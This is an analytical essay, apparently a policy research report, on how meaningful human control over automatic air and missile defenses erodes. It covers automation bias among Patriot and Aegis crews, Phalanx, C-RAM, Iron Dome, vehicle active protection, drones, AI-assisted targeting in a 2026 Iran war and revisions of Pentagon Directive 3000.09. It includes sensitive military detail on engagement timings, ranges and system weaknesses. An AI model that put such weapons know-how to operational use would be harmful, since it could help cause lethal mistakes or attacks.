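The fourth premise is that the people left to supervise an automatic weapon cannot really do so. If so, a rule requiring a human decision can stay in force, and someone can sit at the console as it requires, after people have stopped really deciding. The requirement for "positive human control" is easy to meet in this way. As background to that requirement, Hawley cites a statute on strategic missile defenses, which barred agencies from funding any system that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." The clause doesn't specify what that person must know or how much time they must have to think.

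Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) set a higher standard, under which a crew has effective control when it makes the final decision and has both the tools to understand the situation and enough expertise to interpret the information. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked both the tools and the expertise.

### Why supervisors miss the moment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defense branch, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In answer, Hawley first addresses the boredom. Automation gives operators less to do from minute to minute but more to monitor, because a complex system has more parts whose status can change. Watching them is tiring, and few people can stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens.

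An operator whose attention has drifted also loses situation awareness, the running knowledge of what is in the air, what it means and what it will probably do next. Operators who track and identify aircraft by hand build this knowledge as they work, but a supervisor may have to rebuild it after the alarm. Hawley reports considerable evidence that supervisors notice problems later and take longer to regain control. In air defense, that delay leaves less time to decide.

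Operators who rarely run an engagement themselves also lose skill, as pilots do when they rely too much on automated flight controls. Simulators are the usual remedy, but Hawley points out that extreme situations, where a skilled person is most needed, are also the hardest to train for.

Operators trust a machine more with each day it is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a system misclassifies one contact in 1,000 and an operator handles 20 contacts a day. The operator will meet an error about once every 50 days, and on the other days checking will seem like a waste of effort. According to Kahn and colleagues, Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot shortly before its first fatal accident in the United States. McNeill wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

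Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*. People fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow it when it is wrong, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. In severe cases, they follow the machine even when they have evidence that it is wrong.

Speed makes supervision harder, mainly because it leaves people no time to regain an understanding of the situation, but they can lose real control of a slow process too. Kahn and colleagues also describe the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials had more than seconds to decide, yet they found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves than that the software was wrong.

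### Neglect or a human limit

Hawley remarked that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew can stop the system but has no sound basis for deciding when to do so. Kahn and colleagues' version of the remark refers to a *semi-automatic* system, which is a stronger claim because such a system won't fire until someone approves. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrongly identified target.

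If training is the problem, the Army could have done much more about it. Hawley's team developed a demonstration course for soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, with expert instructors and practice designed to build judgment. The team judged its own course a success. Units could then get more training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. According to Armed Forces Journal, reaching even a basic professional level takes several years of full-time work, and the Army's personnel system kept reassigning people before then. Hawley still found the training too short in 2017.

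A short course may even do harm. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite, including Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study of national security decisions, suggests that people who know nothing about a technology tend to reject it, while those who know a little tend to overrate it.

But Hawley became more doubtful that training would be enough. By 2017 he was calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation." He does name organizations that perform dependably in dangerous and unpredictable conditions, such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their success shows that people can stay wary for years. This may not carry over to a Patriot crew, since air traffic controllers direct aircraft throughout a shift rather than waiting for a machine to make a rare mistake.

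The Army also replaced the workaround of keeping launchers on standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This reverses the erosion by putting a person back in the loop. The feature does not help the crew determine whether the object on the screen is a missile, so its value still depends on their information and expertise.

Most of this evidence comes from accidents, tests and specialists in human error. When a supervisor stops a wrong shot, there is no accident to investigate, so such cases are easy to miss. The evidence is therefore useful for understanding how supervision fails, but not for estimating how often it does.

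### The Army and the Navy compared

Patriot and Aegis have such similar automatic functions that comparing them is close to a natural experiment. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army organized itself to favor the machine's decisions, while the Navy organized itself to favor its sailors' decisions.

By 2002, the Army's written guidance had changed along with its habits, reversing the 1984 rule and making automatic engagement the default. The guidance also warned that operators had very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. The instructions for the weapon had therefore weakened human control, although the general requirement of positive human control remained.

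The services also gave the decision to people of different rank. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems around the world, Bode and Watts (2021) note that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the call on the Tornado. On an Aegis ship, the captain is responsible.

| | Patriot before the 2003 shootdowns | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions for automatic fire | Largely the system's programmers | The ship's own officers and senior sailors, with the captain's approval |
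| Who runs an engagement | Two people at consoles | A watch team of ten or twelve under the captain |
| Usual setting | Automatic | No firing doctrine active unless the captain expects a fight |
| What training emphasized | Rapid drills and trust in the system | Human responsibility and the possibility of equipment failure |
| Notable mistaken shootdowns | Two aircraft in 2003, three dead | An airliner in 1988, 290 dead; an F/A-18 in 2024, both crew ejected |

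The comparison shows that a weapon's capabilities do not determine how people use it. Both services faced missiles that left little time to decide, and both had weapons that could fire automatically, but only the Army made automatic fire routine. This is evidence against the idea that speed alone reduces operators to a nominal role.

The comparison doesn't show that the Navy's way is safer, since the Navy's two mistakes in the table killed far more people than the Army's. The systems also weren't assigned to the services at random. A warship has room for a large watch team and can often move away from civilian traffic, while a Patriot battery has a small control station and has to stay near whatever it defends. After 1991 the Army focused mainly on ballistic missiles, which may have justified more automation than the threats Navy crews usually expected. Both services have made so few mistaken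 shots that a single new incident could reverse any ranking.

Operators who distrust the machine may still fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, and recommended getting as many air units as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who followed this advice might shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, despite doubting the equipment.

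A better test would change the practice within one service. The Army did this when it tried a command post modeled on a ship's, but a new test would need better-prepared soldiers.

### Whether air defenses set a precedent

Bode and Watts think the problem extends far beyond two American systems. They cataloged 28 air defense systems that at least 60 countries have operated, and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. The four were Aegis, Patriot, the Buk, which destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor-M1, which destroyed a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

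Several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate and, if necessary, abort in that time. People in a laboratory needed about one-eleventh as long to identify a colored letter, so an operator could certainly press a button within six seconds, but questioning the machine's classification would be much harder.

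More broadly, Bode and Watts argue that states came to treat a reduced human role as normal by operating such systems for decades and handing over one task after another. No government had to announce that a few seconds of supervision are enough. They warn that this unspoken norm could undercut United Nations talks on how much control people must keep over new autonomous weapons. They want international law to require operators to understand how a system selects targets, know the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the system's choices.

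The catalog is better evidence of what these machines can do than of what crews actually do. Bode and Watts drew on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and they caution that secret rules of engagement may keep crews from using the automatic features. Aegis can fire by itself, for example, but captains may sail for months with that function off. Weapon Safe and an upgrade to the French Crotale system, which Bode and Watts mention, suggest that the human role can grow as well as shrink. According to the manufacturer, the upgraded system's infrared camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone.

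Wood (2026) offers a more basic reply to the view that people must control each attack, arguing that they do not have to exercise control at the moment of firing. Someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature, even though the device turns the heating on and off by itself. In the same way, a commander can control a weapon by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, the commander can keep it away from building sites. Wood adds that requiring human control over every attack would outlaw existing missile defenses that few people object to.

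This is a good defense of predelegation, but it depends on the commander knowing and respecting the weapon's weaknesses. The 2003 Patriot deployment would fail Wood's standard. His argument also leaves the fourth premise largely intact, because a rule that relies on the person at the console protects very little if the real control lies in settings chosen beforehand.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes things worse, as when a ship must defend itself faster than people can react, and that illusory control can distract from better safeguards. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes approving fire on the wrong location as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, which wounded two Rangers. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or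 in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns suggest that he is too optimistic about airspace. Whether the target can be mistaken for something else matters more than the environment.

### Approving targets in the Iran war

In the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, the dispute moved from missile defense to the choice of targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the AI-enabled Maven Smart System. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that such tools "amplify human judgment" and had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Representative Rob Wittman was confident that a human was in the loop during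 strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had far too little time to review targets and that mistakes would follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing also warned that human approval may not be enough. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds or less, but that average does not measure review time, since many people can work in parallel and may have started before the war. On that first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November.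 Outdated intelligence can also mislead a reviewer who isn't rushed. But unlike defenders facing an incoming missile, attackers usually have time to check a building, and here they set much of the pace themselves. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

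## Automatic defenses against rockets, mortars and anti-tank missiles

Speed pressure should be most likely to erode human decision-making in weapons built to stop an attack seconds before impact, because their crews have far less time than attackers choosing buildings to strike usually have. These weapons include the Phalanx gun on warships, its land version for shooting down mortar rounds, and the active protection systems that stop anti-tank rockets just short of a vehicle. The vehicle systems fire without human approval, but the US Army added an approval step to the land version of Phalanx, although the gun can work without one.

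### The Phalanx and its two modes

Phalanx entered service in 1980 aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a reference page on naval guns. It combines a six-barrel 20-millimeter gun and its own radars on a single mount, so it can work without the ship's other sensors. Kunstmann (2025) explains in a Navy article on such guns that the Navy wanted automated responses faster than any human could react.

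An engagement follows a fixed sequence. A search radar sweeps the sky, and the computer hands a suspicious contact to a second radar for tracking. The computer uses the contact's speed and course to determine whether it threatens the ship. If it does, the computer recommends fire and the gun shoots. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the system then tracks both the target and the outgoing shells so the computer can keep correcting the aim to bring the two together. When the computer assesses the target as destroyed, the system stops firing and resumes the search.

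In automatic mode, the computer carries out the whole sequence, and an operator can only stop it. In manual mode, the computer still detects the target and classifies it as a threat, but the gun fires only after an operator acts on the recommendation. The Stark's gun was in stand-by during the attack, not in either of these modes.

An operator in manual mode can sometimes fire as early as the gun would in automatic mode. In automatic mode, a version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six threats it detects when they are about 9,100 meters away and engages them at about 3,600 meters. An Exocet missile takes 18 seconds to fly between those two points, so an operator who decides within that time does not delay the first shot. A Sunburn missile takes little more than five seconds, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to question the system's recommendation.

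Stopping the gun in automatic mode is harder. The early version fired 50 shells a second. If a supervisor reacted to a mistake as fast as people in a laboratory identified a colored letter, the gun would still fire more than 25 shells before the supervisor responded.

### Three accidents and a close call

On October 10, 1989, the crew of USS El Paso fired a Phalanx at a target drone in an exercise off the American East Coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Shells struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

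On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile toward the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri's crew launched chaff to confuse it. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri.

On June 4, 1996, an American A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri in an exercise in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

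Manual mode might have prevented the first two accidents. An operator might have chosen not to fire again at the falling drone, and perhaps not to fire at the chaff, though chaff is hard to tell from a missile during an attack. Manual mode would not have saved the A-6, because a person had already decided to fire.

The accidents in 1989 and 1991 also show that the gun can endanger whatever lies behind its target, a risk that has little to do with how the target is chosen. NavWeaps gives the gun a maximum effective range of about 1,500 meters, but its shells can fly about 5,500, so those that miss can hit something kilometers behind the target. A safe decision to fire requires knowing what lies there, which the computer's threat assessment does not cover. A crew can partly address this in advance by keeping ships apart or blocking certain directions of fire.

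The case for automatic fire is just as real. On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. American crews had usually stopped such missiles much farther out. At an Exocet's speed, a missile covers a mile in just over five seconds. A crew can approve a shot in that time only if someone is already watching and has no doubt about the target.

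### What people approve when the gun is on land

In June 2004, the multinational command in Iraq urgently requested protection from mortars and rockets. A land-based Phalanx reached one base there in May 2005, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a fiscal year 2006 review by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. C-RAM is the Army's name for the whole system of radars, alarms and guns.

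First, radars scan for rounds in flight. One of them covers all directions out to about 7.5 kilometers and predicts where a round came from and where it will land. It sends these predictions to a command post, where software combines them with reports from other radars and alerts both the gun and the people near the expected impact. The gun's own radar then picks up the round. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), the gun engages only rounds predicted to land inside the protected area.

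Soldiers in an engagement operations cell must then approve firing, Brabenec (2009) reports in an Army article on the training of the guns' operators. The sailor at the gun then takes a last look to make sure the target is not a coalition aircraft. Alperin (2009), in *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*, adds that at one large base in Iraq any incoming mortar round had to be confirmed before the gun would fire. Alperin does not say whether a person or another radar confirmed it, but Kenney's Army report, cited earlier, also describes a human operator who certified the target.

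These people therefore have to confirm only that the contact is an incoming round and not a friendly aircraft. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, they do not have to guess anyone's intentions, because a mortar round heading for a barracks can only be an attack. They can also do much of the work before the attack by keeping track of which friendly aircraft are near the base.

The crew still has to act quickly. NavWeaps reports that the land gun's shells are effective against mortar rounds out to 2,000 meters and take 3.69 seconds to travel that far. In the earlier example, radar detected a mortar round 3.5 kilometers away, moving at 200 meters per second. That round reaches the 2,000-meter mark after 7.5 seconds, so the gun would have to fire within 3.8 seconds of detection to hit it there. If the crew accepts a hit at 500 meters instead, it has a little over 14 seconds before the gun must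 fire, though tracking the round takes up part of that time. Detecting the round sooner after launch would give the crew more time, since a mortar round fired from 5 kilometers away stays in the air for about half a minute.

Other safeguards for friendly aircraft are in the software. Raytheon, the gun's maker, advertised programmable sectors in which the gun will not fire (Martin, 2007, *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*). *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control*, a data sheet from Northrop Grumman, which developed the command-post software, explains that checking where aircraft are when the order is given is not enough, because they could move into danger during the engagement. A helicopter flying at 70 meters per second covers more than 250 meters while the shells travel 2,000 meters.

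The land version fires shells that explode by themselves if they hit nothing, instead of the Navy's solid tungsten rounds, which would come down on the base or its neighbors if they missed. Martin's briefing says in one place that this "eliminates" collateral damage and in another that it "reduces" it. The weaker claim is more believable. At the gun's highest rate of 75 shells a second, a two-second burst fires 150 shells. If one in 100 failed to explode, one or two live shells would fall nearby.

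The testing office judged C-RAM very effective at reducing casualties. But its review describes seven bases with the sensors and alarms, and only one with the gun. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from warning people to take cover, which requires no decision to fire. The review also calls the crews' procedures ad hoc, so the approval step may have varied from base to base.

The gun could work without this step, since Martin lists both "man-in-the-loop" and autonomous operation among its options. The Army also did not have much more time to respond than the Navy. The same gun probably got more human control on land because a mistake was more likely to kill someone at a base in Iraq, with friendly aircraft overhead and people living around it, than at sea, where a ship under missile attack often has open water on most sides.

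### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, uses interceptor missiles instead of a gun and protects a much larger area. Its radar detects a rocket, and a control center calculates where it will land. The system ignores rockets headed for open ground and recommends intercepting the others. In most published accounts, an operator in the control center has to approve the launch.

The operator often has more time than a C-RAM crew. Ignoring air resistance and the time its engine burns, a rocket fired for maximum range stays in the air for

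flight time = √(2 × range ÷ 9.8)

with range in meters and time in seconds. This gives about two minutes for a rocket that reaches 70 kilometers, but only about half a minute for one that reaches 5. Detection and the interceptor's own flight take up part of that.

As with C-RAM, the operator mostly confirms a calculation that nobody could do by hand in time. This is easiest when rockets arrive one at a time, but if 20 arrive within a minute, the operator has three seconds for each, and human control could become nominal. Checking the sky for friendly aircraft is probably the most valuable thing the operator can do, because a mistaken launch could kill an aircrew rather than just waste an expensive missile.

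### Active protection on vehicles

Active protection systems defend tanks against rockets and anti-tank missiles, engaging them within meters of the vehicle. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) counted 17 models that physically strike the incoming weapon, all designed to detect, select and engage it without human help.

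The oldest of these systems, the Soviet Drozd of 1978, covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew chose what to protect by turning the turret. Arena, a later Russian system, uses radar and a ring of explosive charges around the turret. Israel's Trophy uses radars and fires a cluster of projectiles to destroy the incoming weapon or set it off early. Iron Fist, also Israeli, combines radar with optical sensors and fires a small explosive projectile that destroys the incoming weapon or knocks it off course.

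These defenses must all react very fast. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system reacting in 300 milliseconds could stop only typical anti-tank missiles fired from at least 400 meters away. A system reacting in half a millisecond could stop one fired from within 10 meters. People in the laboratory needed 550 milliseconds to choose between two buttons. If the minimum distance grows in proportion to the delay, adding those 550 milliseconds to the slower system would raise its minimum from 400 meters to more than 1,100. The vehicle would be unprotected against anything fired from closer, including the RPG-7 grenade in the earlier table.

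The argument for leaving people out of the decision is weaker when the missile is fired from far away. A guided missile that averages 300 meters per second takes more than 13 seconds to fly 4 kilometers, so a crew that saw the launch could in principle approve the intercept. They would learn little about the missile in that time, because anything flying at a tank that fast is a threat, but they could check whether their own infantry was next to the vehicle.

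Many of these systems stop the incoming weapon with an explosion, which can endanger nearby soldiers. Published descriptions of Arena give a danger zone of 20 to 30 meters for people on foot, and infantry often walk close to tanks to protect them. The crew can switch the system off, but only before a rocket is in the air. Leonardo DRS, Trophy's American seller, advertises protection zones that the user can define in advance (*Trophy Active Protection System*). Controlling the risk to infantry therefore depends on where they walk and how the crew sets the system beforehand.

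The US military took this danger seriously for decades. SIPRI reports that the military pioneered the technology but by 2017 had never formally fielded such a system, apparently because of the short reaction times, possible countermeasures, and the threat to civilians and friendly troops. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) still listed whether existing systems were safe enough as an open issue for lawmakers.

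One alternative to blowing up the missile was to disrupt its guidance. European Security & Defence's *Active protection systems* (2024) lists smoke screens, jammers and lasers that blind a missile's optics. An Army official quoted in Defense Daily's *Army Considering Vehicle Active Protection Systems In Light Of Recent Safety Advances* estimated that electronic means could defeat up to 90 percent of guided anti-tank missiles without endangering troops on foot. But these methods don't work against unguided grenades, which give a crew the least time to react.

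In 2017, the Army began an expedited program to fit existing systems to its vehicles, as part of an effort to deter Russia in Europe. By the following year it had decided to buy Trophy for four armored brigades, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. It had become more willing to accept the risk to bystanders because possible enemies had better weapons. This fits the second premise, that going without automation has drawbacks, but the Army had hesitated because of that risk, not because of the loss of a human decision.

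### How well vehicle systems have worked

Israeli tanks used Trophy in Gaza in 2014. According to SIPRI, the Israeli military reported far fewer losses of armored vehicles than in its 2006 war in Lebanon. The comparison probably overstates Trophy's effect, since the two wars differed in enemy, terrain and tactics. SIPRI also says Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties. That is encouraging, but SIPRI cautions that the systems had seen little combat and that outsiders knew little about the rules for using them.

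American tests allow a more controlled comparison. Trophy intercepted most of the threats fired at Abrams tanks in fiscal year 2022, and the tanks' own armor gave enough protection against the rest, according to DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*. The same report found that Iron Fist had improved since 2018, when some of its projectiles failed to explode and its launcher lost power, but still had problems. Shephard Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront* reports that Iron Fist's maker has since received a $228 million order to equip Bradley fighting vehicles.

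A third system, Iron Curtain, regularly left damage in the armor of the Stryker, a lighter vehicle, even when the system hit its target. The Army did not adopt Iron Curtain. These tests measure whether a system protects the vehicle, and they provide much less information about what happens to a soldier standing beside it.

### Whether a human decision was lost

At sea, people did lose a decision they had once made. In 1973, the Navy tried out two Army guns on USS Coontz, the ship whose crew later prepared promptly for an Iraqi Mirage. NavWeaps describes one of the guns as manually controlled, with a gunner who aimed through a sight and received the range by telephone. Phalanx took over finding, evaluating and aiming at targets, and in automatic mode it also took over firing. Captains could now choose whether to leave the decision to fire with a person, and some, such as Brindel, did so by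 using manual mode.

Before active protection systems, tank crews could not stop a grenade already in flight, so they had no comparable practice of approving each intercept for speed pressure to erode. These systems do create a new risk, because a tank may set off an explosion near its own infantry at a moment no one has chosen. A rule about human decisions could sensibly cover that risk.

The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II, a robotic sentry gun, to detect, warn and shoot a person by itself. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the command to fire. The company reported that all its customers used that mode. This account comes from the manufacturer, but a seller would have little reason to invent customers' doubts about its own product.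 A guard has much more time to respond to an intruder on foot than to a grenade, so the buyers lost little by keeping a person in the loop.

### Why drones are a harder case

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons describe the older defensive systems in similar terms. Scharre and Horowitz note that these systems protect bases and vehicles with people in them, fire at objects rather than people, and have supervisors close enough to shut them off physically. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against such weapons, likewise mentions fixed locations, nearby operators and fixed types of target. These features, and the short range of the guns and vehicle systems, limit the harm a mistake can do. They also help explain why the Pentagon's directive exempts such defenses from senior review.

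Drones undermine the most important of these features, which is that the target is a munition. A mortar round follows a predictable curve, so a computer can calculate its point of impact and ignore the round if it will miss. A drone can turn, so its destination is much harder to predict from its current course. An object of a drone's size and speed may also be a light aircraft, a bird or one of the base's own scout drones. The Army's field manual requires short-range air defense crews to identify every aircraft visually before firing, a rule that would make little sense for mortar rounds.

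The range of targets had begun to widen before small drones became common. In 2007, Martin's briefing listed helicopters, small boats and even "slow civilian aircraft" among the threats a base defense should be able to defeat. As the targets became harder to tell apart, the designers gave operators better means of judging them. The newer Phalanx that the briefing promoted had an infrared camera and control stations. These let operators track and identify targets by eye before engaging them, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from the gun's maker, RTX.

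A small defended area is also less of a safeguard against mistakes when the targets are drones. Mortar rounds fall into a base from outside, but the base's own drones take off and land inside it, so closeness to the gun no longer indicates that an object is hostile. The gun's short range still limits how far away a mistake can do harm. Crews can still turn the system off, but a crew that expects drones at any hour has less reason to do so than one that turns it on for a particular fight.

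A single drone flying at 50 meters per second leaves an operator plenty of time to decide, since it takes 110 seconds to cover the distance that an Exocet covers in 18. But if 20 such drones come at once and one operator checks them in turn, the operator has five and a half seconds for each, about as long as for a single Sunburn.

Vehicle crews face a similar problem. Many active protection systems can already shoot down drones or are being modified to do so, according to TWZ's *Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicles To Get Missile-Swatting Active Protection Systems*. A drone diving at a tank behaves much like a missile, so a system that reacts only to fast objects on a collision course could treat it as one. A drone hovering 50 meters away may be about to attack, or it may belong to the infantry platoon next to the tank. The crew cannot tell which from its motion alone, but because it is hovering,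 they may have time to find out.

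## Written rules, their exceptions and whether the exceptions spread

The Pentagon included an exemption for automatic defenses in both the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09. Comparing the two versions is a direct way to test the fifth premise, that exceptions made for urgent cases widen.

The directive sets a general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and requires three senior officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's 2023 version lists what they must verify. Before development, they check that the design limits how long and over what area the weapon operates, and that it accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they need test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to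 correct unwanted behavior.

An exempt weapon does not need either round of approval, but it must still meet the general standard, pass ordinary testing and go through a legal review.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The exemption in the Department of Defense's 2012 autonomous weapons policy covered human-supervised weapons that defended crewed bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. These weapons could not select people as targets. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) explains the most significant changes in the new version. The table compares the clauses most relevant to the exemption and the review.

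| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | "Materiel targets", meaning equipment | None |
| Defense of staffed bases | Local defense | Also by a weapon located elsewhere on a network | Wider |
| Defense of crewed ships and vehicles | By weapons on board | Also by weapons elsewhere on a network | Wider |
| Defense of uncrewed ships and vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt, even without a time-critical or saturation attack | Wider |
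| Armed drones that lose contact with their operators | Must not select new targets | No such clause | Looser |
| Waiver of the review | For "urgent military operational need", but never for the legal review | For "urgent military need", with no exception for the legal review | Looser |
| Modified weapons | No specific test | New review if the software, mission, surroundings or targets differ substantially | Stricter |
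| Record that a weapon is exempt | Not required | Required | Stricter |

The exemption has widened since the 2012 version, which, Scharre writes, required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A supervisor on a network may be many kilometers away and can stop the weapon only through a data link. If the link fails during an attack, the supervisor can no longer stop the weapon, even though engineers designed it to be supervised.

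The extension to uncrewed craft goes furthest. According to Scharre, the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. This exemption also omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks, so speed can't be the whole reason for it. The case for automatic fire is weaker on an uncrewed vessel than on a crewed one, because a late decision would lose a vessel but no crew. But an uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to run its defenses, which is a reason to automate them even against slow threats.

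The limit on targets remains, and Scharre thinks the new wording left its substance unchanged. However, it restricts the kind of target a weapon may aim at, regardless of who might be inside. His examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles, so a system that mistook an airliner for a fighter would still be aiming at a permitted kind of target.

The 2012 directive came closest to requiring a human decision about each target in its clause on lost contact. The clause covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft, which may attack only targets that a person has selected. If communications failed, these weapons were not allowed to start selecting targets themselves. Jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine, so designers have a strong reason to want drones that can keep operating without contact.

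Dropping the clause has a limited effect, though. The 2012 directive allowed a drone that chose new targets after losing contact only if the three officials approved it. The 2023 version likewise requires their approval for any weapon with a mode "intended" to work autonomously, unless another exemption applies. The main gap is a drone that starts choosing targets because of a design oversight, a case the 2012 clause addressed explicitly.

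The revision also closed a loophole left by the 2012 directive, which let an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group" instead of a single target but did not define the term. A developer could have argued that "enemy tanks" was such a group, so a drone searching for any tank needed no senior review. The 2023 version requires a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and rules out a general class or model.

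This evidence only weakly supports the premise. In its first ten years or so, the exemption expanded to cover more places and more things to defend, but the review became harder to avoid, and one revision is too few to establish a trend. The options exchange in the earlier example, by contrast, widened the exceptions to Rule 717(f) and then deleted the rule within a year.

### Whether there was a human-decision rule to erode

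In May 2025 Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on the 2015 introduction to autonomy, pointed out that the directive had never required a human in the loop. He is right about the text, since the phrase appears in neither version. This reading is neither recent nor limited to people who want more autonomy. Within a week of the directive's release, Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, concluded that it presumed the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. He was writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a broad ban on them.

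If Horowitz is right, the Pentagon did not erode a human-in-the-loop requirement by rewriting this directive, because the directive did not contain one. The directive does require senior officials to decide on a whole class of weapons, which is predelegation at the top of the department. The 2023 revision dropped this requirement for networked defenses and for weapons that protect uncrewed craft, but it did not take an approval step away from any operator. Whether an operator has such a step depends on the weapon, its manuals and the rules of engagement.

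Human control could still erode in practice without any change to the directive. Work observed that many readers think the directive requires a person in or on the loop. A program manager who believes that the Pentagon forbids a weapon is unlikely to propose it, so correcting the mistake could bring more autonomous weapons into development.

It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. The Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the exemptions covered everything, or the approvals were secret. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

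Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision imposed no major new limits but turned a vague process into a procedure people could follow. A clear procedure makes it easier both to reject a dangerous weapon and to approve a new one.

### The 1987 law on boost-phase defenses

An older rule comes much closer to requiring a human in the loop. Section 224 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), the statute Hawley cited, bars federal agencies from planning or funding systems that would let strategic defenses open fire without an "affirmative human decision".

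The ban applies only to defenses against ballistic missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are burning, and the post-boost phase, when they release their warheads. It therefore never covered Patriot, which intercepts missiles near the end of their flight.

The law still appears to be in force. The government's February 2025 compilation prints section 224 as current, while marking section 222 of the same act as repealed. The official notes to the US Code on govinfo list no repeal of section 224. A later copy of those notes, in Counsel Stack's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, includes repeals from December 2025 but also lists none for section 224.

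The notes say that the section "prohibited" such funding, but the past tense is weak evidence that the editors consider it obsolete. The notes also use the past tense for section 223, which the compilation prints as current law. The heading of section 224 mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era plan for a missile shield, but its operative words cover strategic defense in general, so they seem to apply to later programs too.

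The written rule requiring a human decision has lasted almost four decades without Congress adding an exception. This is evidence against the fifth premise, but the rule has been easy to keep because the United States has had no boost-phase defense in service. Congress has repeatedly asked for one. In 2015 it directed the Pentagon to field an airborne system by fiscal year 2025. A 2017 law, since amended, requires the development of a space-based interceptor layer capable of boost-phase defense, subject to funding. The law contains no exception to section 224 and does not mention who would decide to fire.

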